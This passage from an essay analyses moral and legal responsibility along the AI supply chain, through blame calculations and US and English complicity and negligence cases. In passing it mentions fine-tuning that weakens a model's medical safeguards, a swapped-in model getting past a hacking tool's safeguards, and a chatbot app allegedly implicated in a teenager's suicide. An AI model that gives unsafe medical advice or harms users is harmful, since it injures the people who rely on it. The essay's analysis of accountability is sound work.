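The harassment firm in case 2 bought access directly from the developer. In case 3, a hobbyist got the model from the developer and unknowingly weakened its medical safeguards. A company then got the altered model through a model-sharing site and used it in the app that misled the patient about his chest pains.

Real chains are often more complicated. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who fine-tune image models and share them online. Judging by the interviews, most such models combine several others, such as one that is good at lighting and one that produces high-resolution pictures. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network rather than a chain.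 The map leaves out individuals, such as the hobbyist in case 3.

### Who fine-tunes, and why

Some fine-tuners intend harm. The stranger in case 1 did, and he was also the principal, because he made the images himself. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result for others to abuse is a contributor, like the original developer, but is much more to blame, because they removed the safeguards on purpose and can guess who will want the model.

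Other fine-tuners are careless. Kang and colleagues mention a YouTuber who fine-tuned an open language model on posts from an online forum, called it GPT-4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. He may have meant it only as an experiment, but anyone could use it to harass people. He had chosen the training data himself, so he could hardly claim that the model's abusive output surprised him.

The hobbyist in case 3 neither wanted nor foresaw harm. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of fine-tuners causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

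The developer is in a different position when customers fine-tune on its own service, whichever of these motives they have. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues point out that a customer without the weights may be less able to find and fix the risks of a modification than someone who has them. But the service's operator has both the original model and the derivative. If the hobbyist had used such a service, the developer could have asked both models about chest pains and compared the answers before letting anyone use the derivative.

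### Whether distance dilutes responsibility

The developer in case 3 might say that too many other people's decisions came between its release of the model and the patient. The philosopher Adam Hosein has proposed a principle that would support this defence. On his view, each intervening choice reduces the responsibility of people earlier in the chain, and a free choice reduces it more than a coerced one. Hosein was writing about war, where politicians, commanders and soldiers all make choices before a munitions worker's shells kill anyone. He thinks that because of these choices, the other side may not kill most civilians in self-defence.

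A published objection compares two ways of burning down a house. In one, ten people who know that the owner is trapped inside pass logs along a line, and the last person throws them on the fire. In the other, the same ten stand in a circle around the fire and each throws logs on. If each step along the line reduced responsibility by a fifth, the person at the far end would be about 13% as responsible as the person beside the fire. In the circle, all ten would be equally responsible. Yet the people in both cases know the same facts and want the same result, so it is hard to see why their positions should matter.

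Hosein's defenders could reply that the ten are acting together, and that distance matters only between people with no common plan. The objection includes a further example to meet this reply. A man tells the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman. A desk officer, his superiors, the men who raid the house and the people who put her on a train all make choices before she is killed in a camp. The informer takes no part in their operation, but their choices don't seem to make him any less responsible for her death.

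The objection is convincing when contributors know what they are contributing to. Distance usually matters because people know less about what happens further along the chain, but the informer knew exactly what would happen. A longer chain also does not always make the outcome harder to foresee, because dividing the work can make it more likely to be finished. A model may be more likely to reach patients if a hobbyist and a company each do part of the work. It would also be odd if responsibility fell with each person added to the chain. The developer would then be less responsible if the hobbyist had handed his half-finished model to a friend who completed the training, even though nothing the developer had done or known would be different.

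A better test is what the developer could foresee. It could foresee that people would adapt its model for medical use and that some of them would be careless. Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safeguards. The developer could not know that this company would skip its tests, but it had no good reason to assume that every company would run them.

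### When the fine-tuner doesn't know

How much the developer is to blame compared with the fine-tuner also depends on what the fine-tuner knows. In Kaiserman's example Unintentional Killer, a woman deceives a man into firing a loaded gun that he believes holds blanks. He has no chance to decide against the killing, so only she could have knowingly prevented it. That makes her more to blame than he is, but Kaiserman still considers her only partly responsible for the death, since the man could have refused to shoot.

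A developer likewise gives the hobbyist a reason not to check its safeguards when it falsely assures fine-tuners that they will last. Lepora and Goodin's formula can illustrate the effect if we set the badness of the patient's heart damage at 7, assume no shared purpose, and guess the other values.

| What the developer tells fine-tuners | Developer's blame | Hobbyist's blame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
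| Nothing | 7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28 | 7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 | 0.91 |
| That the safeguards will last | 7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.89 | 7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 2.10 |
| That they may not last, with a test that the hobbyist skips | 7 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14 | 7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.47 | 1.61 |

The middle figure in each product is responsibility and the last is contribution. The false assurance raises the developer's responsibility because the developer is lying, and raises its contribution because fewer people will test their models. The assurance also gives the hobbyist a good excuse. A warning does the opposite, because a hobbyist who ignores it knows what he is risking.

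When the developer gives the false assurance, the developer is more to blame and the hobbyist less. Each one's blame changes because of what they did and knew, not because blame passes from one to the other, and the total more than doubles. The company could also cite the assurance in its defence, but less convincingly, because a firm that gives patients medical advice should test its product whatever its suppliers say.

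### Whether the shares must add up to one

People often talk as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility for a harm, so that the more the company bears, the less the developer does. Kaiserman's measure of causal contribution may encourage this view, because the shares of the events that jointly cause a harm always add up to one.

Blame doesn't work that way. Suppose that in case 3 the patient's chance of heart damage was 2% given the release of the model, 6% given the fine-tuning, 24% given the company's decision to use the derivative, and 48% given his decision to stay at home. Dividing each figure by their sum, 80%, gives contributions of 2.5%, 7.5%, 30% and 60%. The patient's decision contributed most, but he isn't to blame for trusting an app made for patients. The other three contributions add up to only 40%, and the remaining 60% of the blame doesn't pass to anyone else.

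Shares of responsibility can also add up to more than one. The two gunmen who fire at once are each fully responsible for the death, so their shares total two. The developer in case 3 therefore can't clear itself by proving how badly the company behaved.

Compensation is different because the patient's losses are a fixed sum. If he has lost £200,000, he should receive £200,000 in total, and he shouldn't have to wait while the others argue about their shares. A company that has paid him in full could then fairly ask the developer or the hobbyist for a contribution.

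The philosopher Luciano Floridi has a proposal for harms that arise from many small acts, none of them good or bad in itself. As Happe and colleagues describe it, everyone who causally contributed to such a harm is by default fully rather than partly responsible, whatever they intended. Other considerations can override this default. In case 3, the developer, the hobbyist, the sharing site and the company would all start with full responsibility, so none of them could leave the matter to the others.

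Happe and colleagues object with the example of someone who builds an AI hacking tool with the best safeguards available. A user later replaces the model inside it with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards in a way that nobody could have predicted. They argue that blaming the toolmaker would hold him responsible for a problem he could neither foresee nor prevent when he built the tool. Floridi could answer that his default can be overridden in such cases. But if foresight and control decide when to override the default, then blame depends mostly on them rather than on the default. His rule is more useful for deciding who has to explain themselves after a harm than for deciding how much anyone is to blame.

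### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by many people.

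*No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem in AI, where sharing responsibility among roles and teams can dilute it until nobody is answerable. It finds similar gaps between organisations. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few companies keep records good enough to show where in the chain something went wrong. As a result, each participant can plausibly blame another.

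Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. That describes case 3 better. The company, the hobbyist or the sharing site could have asked the finished model about chest pains, and the developer could have checked whether its safeguard survived ordinary fine-tuning. But each of them could expect someone else to do the testing.

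Suppose each of the four has a 70% chance of catching the fault if it believes it is the last line of defence. The chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If each relies on the others and makes a cursory check with a 20% chance of catching the fault, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The fault is then about 50 times as likely to reach patients, even though each party's only failing was a cursory check.

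Blaming people after a harm doesn't ensure that anyone will check for problems next time. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young therefore proposed a social connection model of responsibility alongside the usual model of individual liability. She was mainly concerned with the exploitation of factory workers. In her model, people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy, and she expected more from those with the most power over the process.

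In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) combines Young's model with the work of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. For Buddeberg, this means people who develop and use AI must work with the people it affects to keep examining both the AI and the rules that govern it. She intends this shared responsibility to support individual responsibility, not to replace it.

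Apel's point about assigning tasks is the most useful part of this for case 3, because nobody was assigned to check whether the safeguard had survived. The developer could publish the tests it used on the original model, and the sharing site could ask everyone who uploads a medical derivative whether they have run those tests. But a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect, and the patient still needs a judgement about what each party did to know whom to hold to account.

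### How people in the chain see their duties

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Engineers build AI systems from separate modules so that they can work on one without understanding the rest, and those interviewed often saw possible harms as the responsibility of people before or after them in the chain. Widder and Nafus partly blame the guidelines, which are written as if an engineer could see and control a whole system. They would rather ask engineers to answer for the relationships they actually have, which might include those with the people who use their module.

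Kang and colleagues spoke to 19 model creators, all living in the United States, 17 of whom made models as a hobby. Twelve wanted sharing sites to act decisively against models that could cause serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they built on other people's models and couldn't be confident that their own were safe. One creator drew "a line between the creator responsibility and user accountability". He thought he should avoid harmful training data and document his model, but users should answer for what they did with it. Another had found people making pornography with his model against his wishes.

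Some creators were careful. One tested models before using them, having come across harmful ones while combining other people's work. But creators usually documented how others could use a model and whom they should credit, and said little about how they had trained it, which the company in case 3 would have needed to know. Many creators belonged to private online communities that punished members for copying each other's work but did not strictly enforce rules against harmful models unless the harm affected members.

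Neither study shows how most engineers or hobbyists behave. Kang and colleagues' participants made pictures rather than medical chatbots, and in pilot interviews the researchers saw signs that people were giving answers that would make them look good. Real practice may therefore be less careful than the interviews suggest. An engineer who thinks that testing is somebody else's job may also be wrong. But the interviews suggest that the danger illustrated by the 41% figure in the example is real, since people at different points in the chain expect others to deal with the harm.

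### A verdict on case 3

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The organisation that deploys the system would remain primarily responsible, even though its suppliers may not know about the risks or may not have told it about them. This is a sensible way to judge case 3.

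The company is most to blame. It decided to give the model to patients, knew that they might act on the answers, and had the last chance to test those answers. If it knew nothing about how the hobbyist had trained the model, it had more reason to be careful. It was reckless if it suspected that a stranger's free model might be unsafe, and negligent if it never considered this.

The hobbyist is slightly to blame. He meant well and earned nothing, but he was training a medical model to be less evasive, so he should have checked whether it still gave urgent warnings. If he had labelled it an untested experiment that nobody should use with patients, he would bear almost no blame. He probably has few legal duties as a model developer, since Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few fine-tuners to have such duties. The sharing site bears little blame unless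 it recommended the model or ignored complaints about it, and the patient bears none.

The developer's share of responsibility depends mainly on what it told fine-tuners. If it knew that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken its safeguards and said nothing, it is mildly complicit in the company's negligence. Its score of 0.28 is well below the 0.84 for the developer in case 1. The gap is reasonable because the misuse in case 1 was better documented and fewer people could have prevented it. If the developer gave a clear warning and published a test, it did most of what anyone could reasonably expect, and it bears very little blame even though the hobbyist ignored the warning. If it falsely assured people that the safeguards would last, it is seriously to blame, more so than the hobbyist who believed it.

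If the hobbyist had fine-tuned the model on the developer's own service, the developer's silence would be much harder to excuse, because it would have had the training files, the fine-tuned model and the tests it had used on the original. If the developer didn't rerun those tests before letting the company put the fine-tuned model into an app, it would be moderately complicit, however many people stood between it and the patient.

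## When the law holds a supplier liable for another's wrong

A developer can be morally complicit in a harm without being legally liable for it. The victims in case 2 could sue the developer for its own carelessness, for example under negligence or product liability. Or they could try to hold it liable for helping the harassment firm, which is called secondary liability. In criminal law, secondary liability lets the state punish an accomplice, and in civil law it lets a victim claim compensation from one. In both, judges have long disagreed about whether a supplier is liable if it knows what a buyer plans and doesn't care.

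### Purpose or knowledge

In the 1930s a man named Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to Regno in the Bronx. Regno resold them to Dorsey, whom police caught trying to pass them in Brooklyn. All three knew the notes were fake. A jury convicted Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes, on the argument that Peoni knew Regno would probably resell them. Judge Learned Hand (1938) reversed the conviction in *United States v. Peoni*. Hand reviewed centuries of legal definitions and found that they all required the accomplice to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and that none depended on how probable the crime was. Peoni did not meet this requirement because he had no interest in where the notes went once Regno had paid him.

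Hand quotes a 1755 opinion that someone can be an accessory through a third person, as when a man hires an agent to hire a killer, so Peoni's distance from Dorsey was not enough to protect him. He escaped liability because it made no difference to him whether Dorsey ever got the notes. By the same reasoning, the developer in case 3 would not be an accomplice of a company it had never heard of, however predictable it was that some company would use a derivative carelessly.

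Hand also worried that if a seller were criminally responsible for everyone who later held the notes, prosecutors could try him wherever one of them turned up, perhaps thousands of miles away. He thought an innocent person who took a note from Dorsey could sue Peoni for the loss. In Hand's view, then, the purpose requirement limited punishment, but Peoni could still owe compensation for consequences he had merely made likely.

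Two years later, in another federal court, Parker (1940) held in *Backun v. United States* that anyone who sells goods knowing that the buyer will use them for a felony, a serious crime, helps to commit it. Zucker had been found at a pawnshop in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a lot of silverware, some of it stolen. He testified that he had bought it in New York for $1,400 from Backun, who kept it hidden in a closet and a cellar. Second-hand silver did not sell in New York but sold well in the South, and Backun knew that Zucker travelled there. Parker reasoned that a man who knowingly sold a gun for a murder could hardly defend himself by showing that he had charged the full price. When a seller knows of a planned felony, Parker wrote, his will "assents to its commission", because he could always refuse the sale.

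Parker was arguing against *United States v. Falcone*, an earlier case about people who supplied illegal distillers, and against the idea that an accomplice needs a stake in the crime. But he went further than he had to, because Backun may have met Hand's test as well. According to Zucker, Backun sold the silver to him precisely because he would take it south. Parker also confined his rule to felonies, reasoning that every citizen has a moral duty to prevent them. Backun still won his appeal, because prosecutors had not shown that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000, the minimum for the offence.

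English judges settled on knowledge as the test for a supplier's liability. The remark Kaiserman quotes, about a gun-seller who doesn't care whether the victim lives or dies, comes from *National Coal Board v Gamble*, a 1958 case about an overloaded lorry. A Coal Board employee who ran a weighbridge told the driver that his load was too heavy, then gave him a ticket and let him drive away. The judges upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence. It was enough that the employee knew the facts and helped, even if he didn't want an overloaded lorry on the road.

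The UK Supreme Court restated the English rule in *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016). An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. The judges say an arms supplier can meet this standard without wanting a crime to happen, because he may not know what the buyer will do. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the help affected the outcome, so a supplier has little room to argue that the criminal would have managed without him. The Alabama judges who convicted Tally over the withheld telegram took the same view. Help can still be too remote to count if it has become mere background by the time of the crime.

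An accomplice doesn't need to know every detail of the crime. Hughes and Toulson discuss Maxwell, a member of a Northern Irish terrorist group, who guided a carload of men to a country inn. He knew they would attack it but not whether they would shoot, bomb or burn it. The judges held that he knew enough to be an accomplice. A developer that has read the harassment firm's logs knows at least as much about its customer. If the harassment is a crime, an English court could well convict the developer. Hand would probably have acquitted it, because the developer only wants the fees. The developer in case 1 would not be an accomplice under either rule, because it knows only that some strangers will commit some crimes, whereas Maxwell knew which men he was guiding.

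Devlin, one of the judges in *National Coal Board v Gamble*, pointed out the oddity that, in English law, someone who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer is an accessory to murder, but the sale alone does not make him liable in tort to the victim's family. Hand had assumed almost the opposite, that a supplier could owe compensation without having committed a crime. It seems unlikely that both rules follow from the nature of complicity.

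### Twitter and the pharmacy

Between 2023 and 2026 the US Supreme Court decided four civil cases about companies whose products or services had allegedly helped others do wrong, and the companies won all four. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued several social media companies under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows claims against those who aid and abet terrorism. ISIS supporters had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies allegedly knew this, did too little to remove the accounts, and had algorithms that recommended ISIS content to users.

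The justices unanimously held that this was not enough. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* gives the test as "conscious and culpable participation" in the wrong. Justice Elena Kagan (2025) later summarized the reasoning in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The companies had the same distant, passive relationship with ISIS as with a billion other users, and gave it no special treatment or advice. A company that merely knows that some bad actors exploit its product does not aid and abet them, even if it could take steps to reduce the harm.

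Kagan contrasts Twitter with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Supreme Court upheld in 1943. Direct Sales supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court recounted that when the Bureau suggested ending discounts of up to 50%, the pharmacy stopped offering them but built the discount into its ordinary price.

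The pharmacy lost because it pursued the trade with special prices and high-pressure selling. An AI developer would be in the same position if its sales team noticed a customer generating 300 times the usual volume of abusive messages and offered him a bulk rate. A developer that publishes a model for everyone is much more like Twitter, and a court applying *Taamneh* would almost certainly dismiss a claim that the developer had aided the stranger in case 1.

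### Gunmakers and the cartels

Mexico has one gun shop, and its government says that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 the government sued seven American gunmakers. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gunmakers over crimes others commit with their guns, but it makes an exception for companies that knowingly break gun-sale laws, including by aiding and abetting someone else's illegal sale. Mexico therefore alleged that the gunmakers had aided and abetted the American dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

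Mexico alleged that the gunmakers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to the cartels. Colt, for example, made a pistol called El Jefe and another bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

Writing for a unanimous court, Kagan rejected all three arguments. Drawing on earlier cases, she reasoned that aiding and abetting usually concerns a specific crime, and that someone accused of helping with a whole category of crimes must have taken part in a correspondingly pervasive way. Failing to act is rarely enough without a separate duty to act, and an ordinary merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some customers will misuse her goods. Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers or any particular sale. The gunmakers sold to dealers only through independent distributors, and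 the pistols might also appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

Kagan's treatment of known wrongdoers is more troubling. She thought it "far from clear" that a gunmaker would be an accomplice even if it knew which dealers were breaking the law, provided it sold to them on the same terms as to everyone else. Gardner and Kaiserman would disagree. If a gunmaker knows that a dealer is arming a cartel, supplying that dealer is no less a contribution because the gunmaker also supplies honest dealers at the same price. Equal treatment is good evidence that a company has no special wish to help criminals, but it does little to excuse a company that knows it is helping one.

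A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also called *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), criticises the ruling on different grounds. It starts from the premise that companies have no incentive to reduce the harm they impose on others if the activity causing it is profitable, and that tort law can supply one by making them pay. It objects that the justices extended gunmakers' protection by treating their conduct as "nonfeasance", a failure to act. This is a good objection for at least the first of Mexico's complaints, because shipping guns that will reach a dealer is an act, even though failing to supervise him is an omission. It would be just as misleading to call it nonfeasance when an API provider leaves a harasser's account open.

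Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result and wrote that Congress passed the statute because campaigners were using lawsuits to impose safety measures that legislatures had declined to require. On that view, the gunmakers won partly because legislatures rather than courts should make gun policy, a reason that has little to do with complicity.

### Cox and the music pirates

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music publishers sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to copy music illegally. Cox warned and temporarily suspended subscribers, and after 13 notices it could cut them off permanently. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of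 the infringement that the notices identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its users' copyright infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. The software company Grokster encouraged infringement by promoting its file-sharing program to people who wanted free music. The maker of the Betamax video recorder did neither, because people could also use the machine to record a programme and watch it later. Selling internet access to someone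 known to infringe copyright does not meet either test.

For over fifty years, appeals courts had used a different test, which made a supplier liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected that test. Justice Thomas gave little argument for why an indifferent supplier should escape liability. He relied mainly on precedent and on the principle that Congress normally says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong.

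Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed only with the result. She thought the earlier cases had left room for ordinary aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help but allows a court to infer that intention from what the helper knew. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court can find that he intended to aid the shooting, even if he didn't want it to happen. Cox knew much less. A notice identifies an internet connection, which may serve a family, a coffee shop or a whole dormitory, and Cox could not tell which of the users had copied the music or who would do it next.

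In one of Sotomayor's examples of how far the majority's rule goes, a customer tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the rule, the new provider can sign him up without risking liability. Congress had offered internet providers a "safe harbor", which protects them from liability if they cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sotomayor argued that providers no longer need this protection, so Cox is now free to abandon its warnings.

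The lawyers who advised the court had also disagreed about whether knowledge is enough to make a provider liable. The U.S. government (2025) argued that a provider is not liable for failing to cut off accounts that it is substantially certain people will use to infringe. The law professor Bruce Boyden (2025) argued that knowledge is the right standard, as in aiding and abetting generally, and that the jury had ample evidence of it.

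The *Cox* ruling will probably protect many AI developers from copyright claims over what their users do. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that when people use generative AI to copy existing works, lawsuits against the companies supplying the tools will be harder to win. The maker of Betamax had no dealings with its customers after the sale, but according to AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, *Cox* gives the same protection to providers that continue to deal with theirs. A developer that offers its model through an API could therefore benefit as much as one that publishes weights, though it has far more power to stop an infringer.

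But a developer has a weaker claim to this protection than Cox. Cox carried files made by other people, while an image model makes the picture itself, so a copyright owner might accuse the developer of infringing directly. The result could also depend on which product a court examines. A general image model has plenty of lawful uses, but a version that someone has fine-tuned to reproduce one living artist's pictures may have hardly any.

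### Cisco and Falun Gong

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party banned Falun Gong, a religious movement. Members who were tortured or whose relatives disappeared sued Cisco Systems, an American technology company. They alleged that Cisco had designed the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the authorities used to find them. Because a lower court had dismissed the suit at the outset, the justices had to assume that the allegations were true.

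The allegations, as Sotomayor recounts them in her dissent, go well beyond selling routers to a government. Chinese engineers could not build the system, so the Party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco's executives met Chinese leaders to support the campaign against Falun Gong. The company promised in its marketing materials to tailor the equipment to that campaign, and in its internal files it called Falun Gong members "viruses". Engineers in California then built tools to identify believers by their internet use and kept upgrading the tools for years.

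If this is true, Cisco would be complicit on almost any theory. Lepora and Goodin would call it a co-principal, like the consultants in their example who customise a biometric database for an oppressive regime. Even Hand might have found here the purpose that was missing in Peoni's case. Cisco still won, because the majority decided that the victims had no right to sue.

Their main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law but doesn't itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to create one. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that judges have no such power, because creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and lawsuits about foreign governments' abuses can interfere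 with foreign policy. Since there is no right to sue over the abuse, there can be none over helping with it. The ruling therefore blocks claims against most principals as well as their accomplices, and it doesn't address whether helping a torturer is wrong.

One victim also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett held that a helper does not subject anyone to torture, although someone who orders it might. Kagan and Jackson agreed with her reading of the word, and only Sotomayor disagreed. All three dissented on the older statute. Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She also wrote that everyone accepted that Cisco would have violated international law if the allegations were true.

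The majority noted that few victims had won such cases in court but that many had obtained large settlements, which will now be harder to get. Other defendants soon used the decision. In July 2026 the military contractor CACI (2026) asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the abuse of detainees in Iraq, arguing that under *Cisco* the trial court had never had the power to hear the claims.

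### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff accused Google of contributing to harm caused by another company's app. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed similar technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. Google responded that it had not designed or run the app.

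In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including a product liability claim that Google had made a component of a defective product and a claim that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Conway thought Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google knew about the product's dangers and gave the company substantial help. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so Conway did not find that any of this had happened.

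No court tested Garcia's allegations, because the parties announced in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms. The ruling gives little guidance on how much help makes an AI supplier liable, but it shows that such a claim can survive a first challenge. Garcia had an advantage over the victims in *Taamneh*, since she could point to Google's close relationship with one company and to specific reasons why Google might have known of the danger. She also sued under Florida law. The Supreme Court's decisions on federal statutes don't bind state courts when they interpret their own law of aiding and abetting, and a state can choose a test that depends on knowledge.

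### Why legal liability is narrower than complicity

The table gives the likely result of each legal test for three developers. The third is the company that built an undressing feature because abusers would pay for it. The test from *Cox* applies only to copyright, so that row is an analogy.

| Test | Case 1: weights published | Case 2: logs read, account left open | Undressing feature sold to abusers |
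|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Knowledge of a crime | Not liable | Liable, if the harassment is a crime | Probably liable |
| Conscious and culpable participation | Not liable | Uncertain | Probably liable |
| Encouragement or a tailored service | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Moral verdict | Mildly complicit | Seriously complicit | Seriously complicit |

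The tests match morality on the undressing feature and differ from it most on case 2. This may be because American judges view complicity differently. Hand's formula, which Kagan still uses, is close to Kutz's view that an accomplice must intend to take part. Kagan's distinction between acting and failing to act also resembles the philosophers' distinction between doing and allowing harm. These judges seem to believe that an indifferent supplier's conduct falls short of helping.

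But English judges inherited the same legal tradition and convict the indifferent gun-seller, so the concept of an accomplice can't by itself require a purpose. The American judges' other reasons are mostly practical or constitutional, and they don't make the supplier less blameworthy. Hand feared trials in distant places, Thomas and Barrett left new forms of liability to Congress, and Kagan was applying a statute that Congress wrote to protect gunmakers.

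Judges also have good reason to set the threshold for criminal complicity high and let slight contributors go. Hughes and Toulson describe it as a fundamental principle that an accomplice is guilty of the same offence as the principal. Moral blame comes in degrees, so it makes sense to call the developer in case 1 mildly complicit, but a court must either convict it of the full offence or acquit it.

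In civil cases the usual worry is over-deterrence, where liability stops people from doing useful things. Suppose a free open-weight model is worth £500,000 to its users, and a few of them do £200,000 of harm with it. People are £300,000 better off in total, but a developer that earned nothing from the model and had to pay for all the harm would never publish it. Without liability, though, the developer has no financial reason to spend £20,000 on a safeguard that would halve the harm and save the victims £100,000. The *Harvard Law Review* comment describes this problem.

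Over-deterrence is a weaker reason to protect a developer that charges for its model. If 10,000 API customers each get £50 of value from the same model, the developer can add £20 to each customer's bill, cover the £200,000 of harm and keep most of its customers. So the argument favours developers that publish weights over API providers, and the moral theories also tend to treat developers that publish weights more leniently.

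The argument for requiring a purpose is weaker still when the supplier knows which customer is doing wrong. If the developer closes the harassment firm's account, it loses one customer and takes nothing useful away from the others. The main danger is mistakes, which were a real problem in *Cox*, where disconnecting one pirate could leave a whole household or dormitory offline. A developer that has read the firm's threats can be sure the firm is doing wrong. The practical reasons for requiring a purpose then largely no longer apply, and the English rule is better. Sotomayor's approach might reach the same result in the United States, because a provider that knows for certain how its next thousand messages will be used could fairly be said to intend to help.

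Unlike a purpose test, a knowledge test gives a provider a reason not to read its logs, unless courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the rule in *Cox*, a provider can read everything and then do nothing without risking liability. Neither rule helps the people the firm is harassing unless the provider also has a duty to look for abuse and stop it.

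## Duties the law places on developers directly

The law places some duties on developers directly, so a victim may have a claim against a developer even without showing that it was anyone's accomplice. Some of these duties require reasonable care, some make a developer liable however careful it was, and others require it to take certain steps before anyone is harmed.

### Negligence

Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and this causes an injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. Learned Hand, the judge who reversed Peoni's conviction, gave a well-known test for negligence in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected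 to prevent. In the earlier example, a £20,000 safeguard would have saved the open-weight model's victims £100,000, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under Hand's test, whatever it knew about particular users.

Another person's wrongdoing doesn't automatically defeat such a claim. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably allows someone else to misbehave. But judges often rule that ordinary sellers owe no duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. Some people in the AI industry think the developer of a general-purpose model should owe no duty regarding its misuse. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible but accepts that the duty may need limits, partly because a developer can't foresee or insure against everything people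 might do with such a model.

Negligence law is least useful to the victims in cases 1 and 2. American courts require people to take care against purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances, and most of the harm to the people in the stranger's images and to the harassment firm's targets is emotional. The firm's targets might have no negligence claim even if the developer had read the firm's logs. Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. That might help the firm's targets if a court counted writing threats as such an act. It would help the people in the images less, because an image model that follows a man's instructions is more like a tool than an agent.

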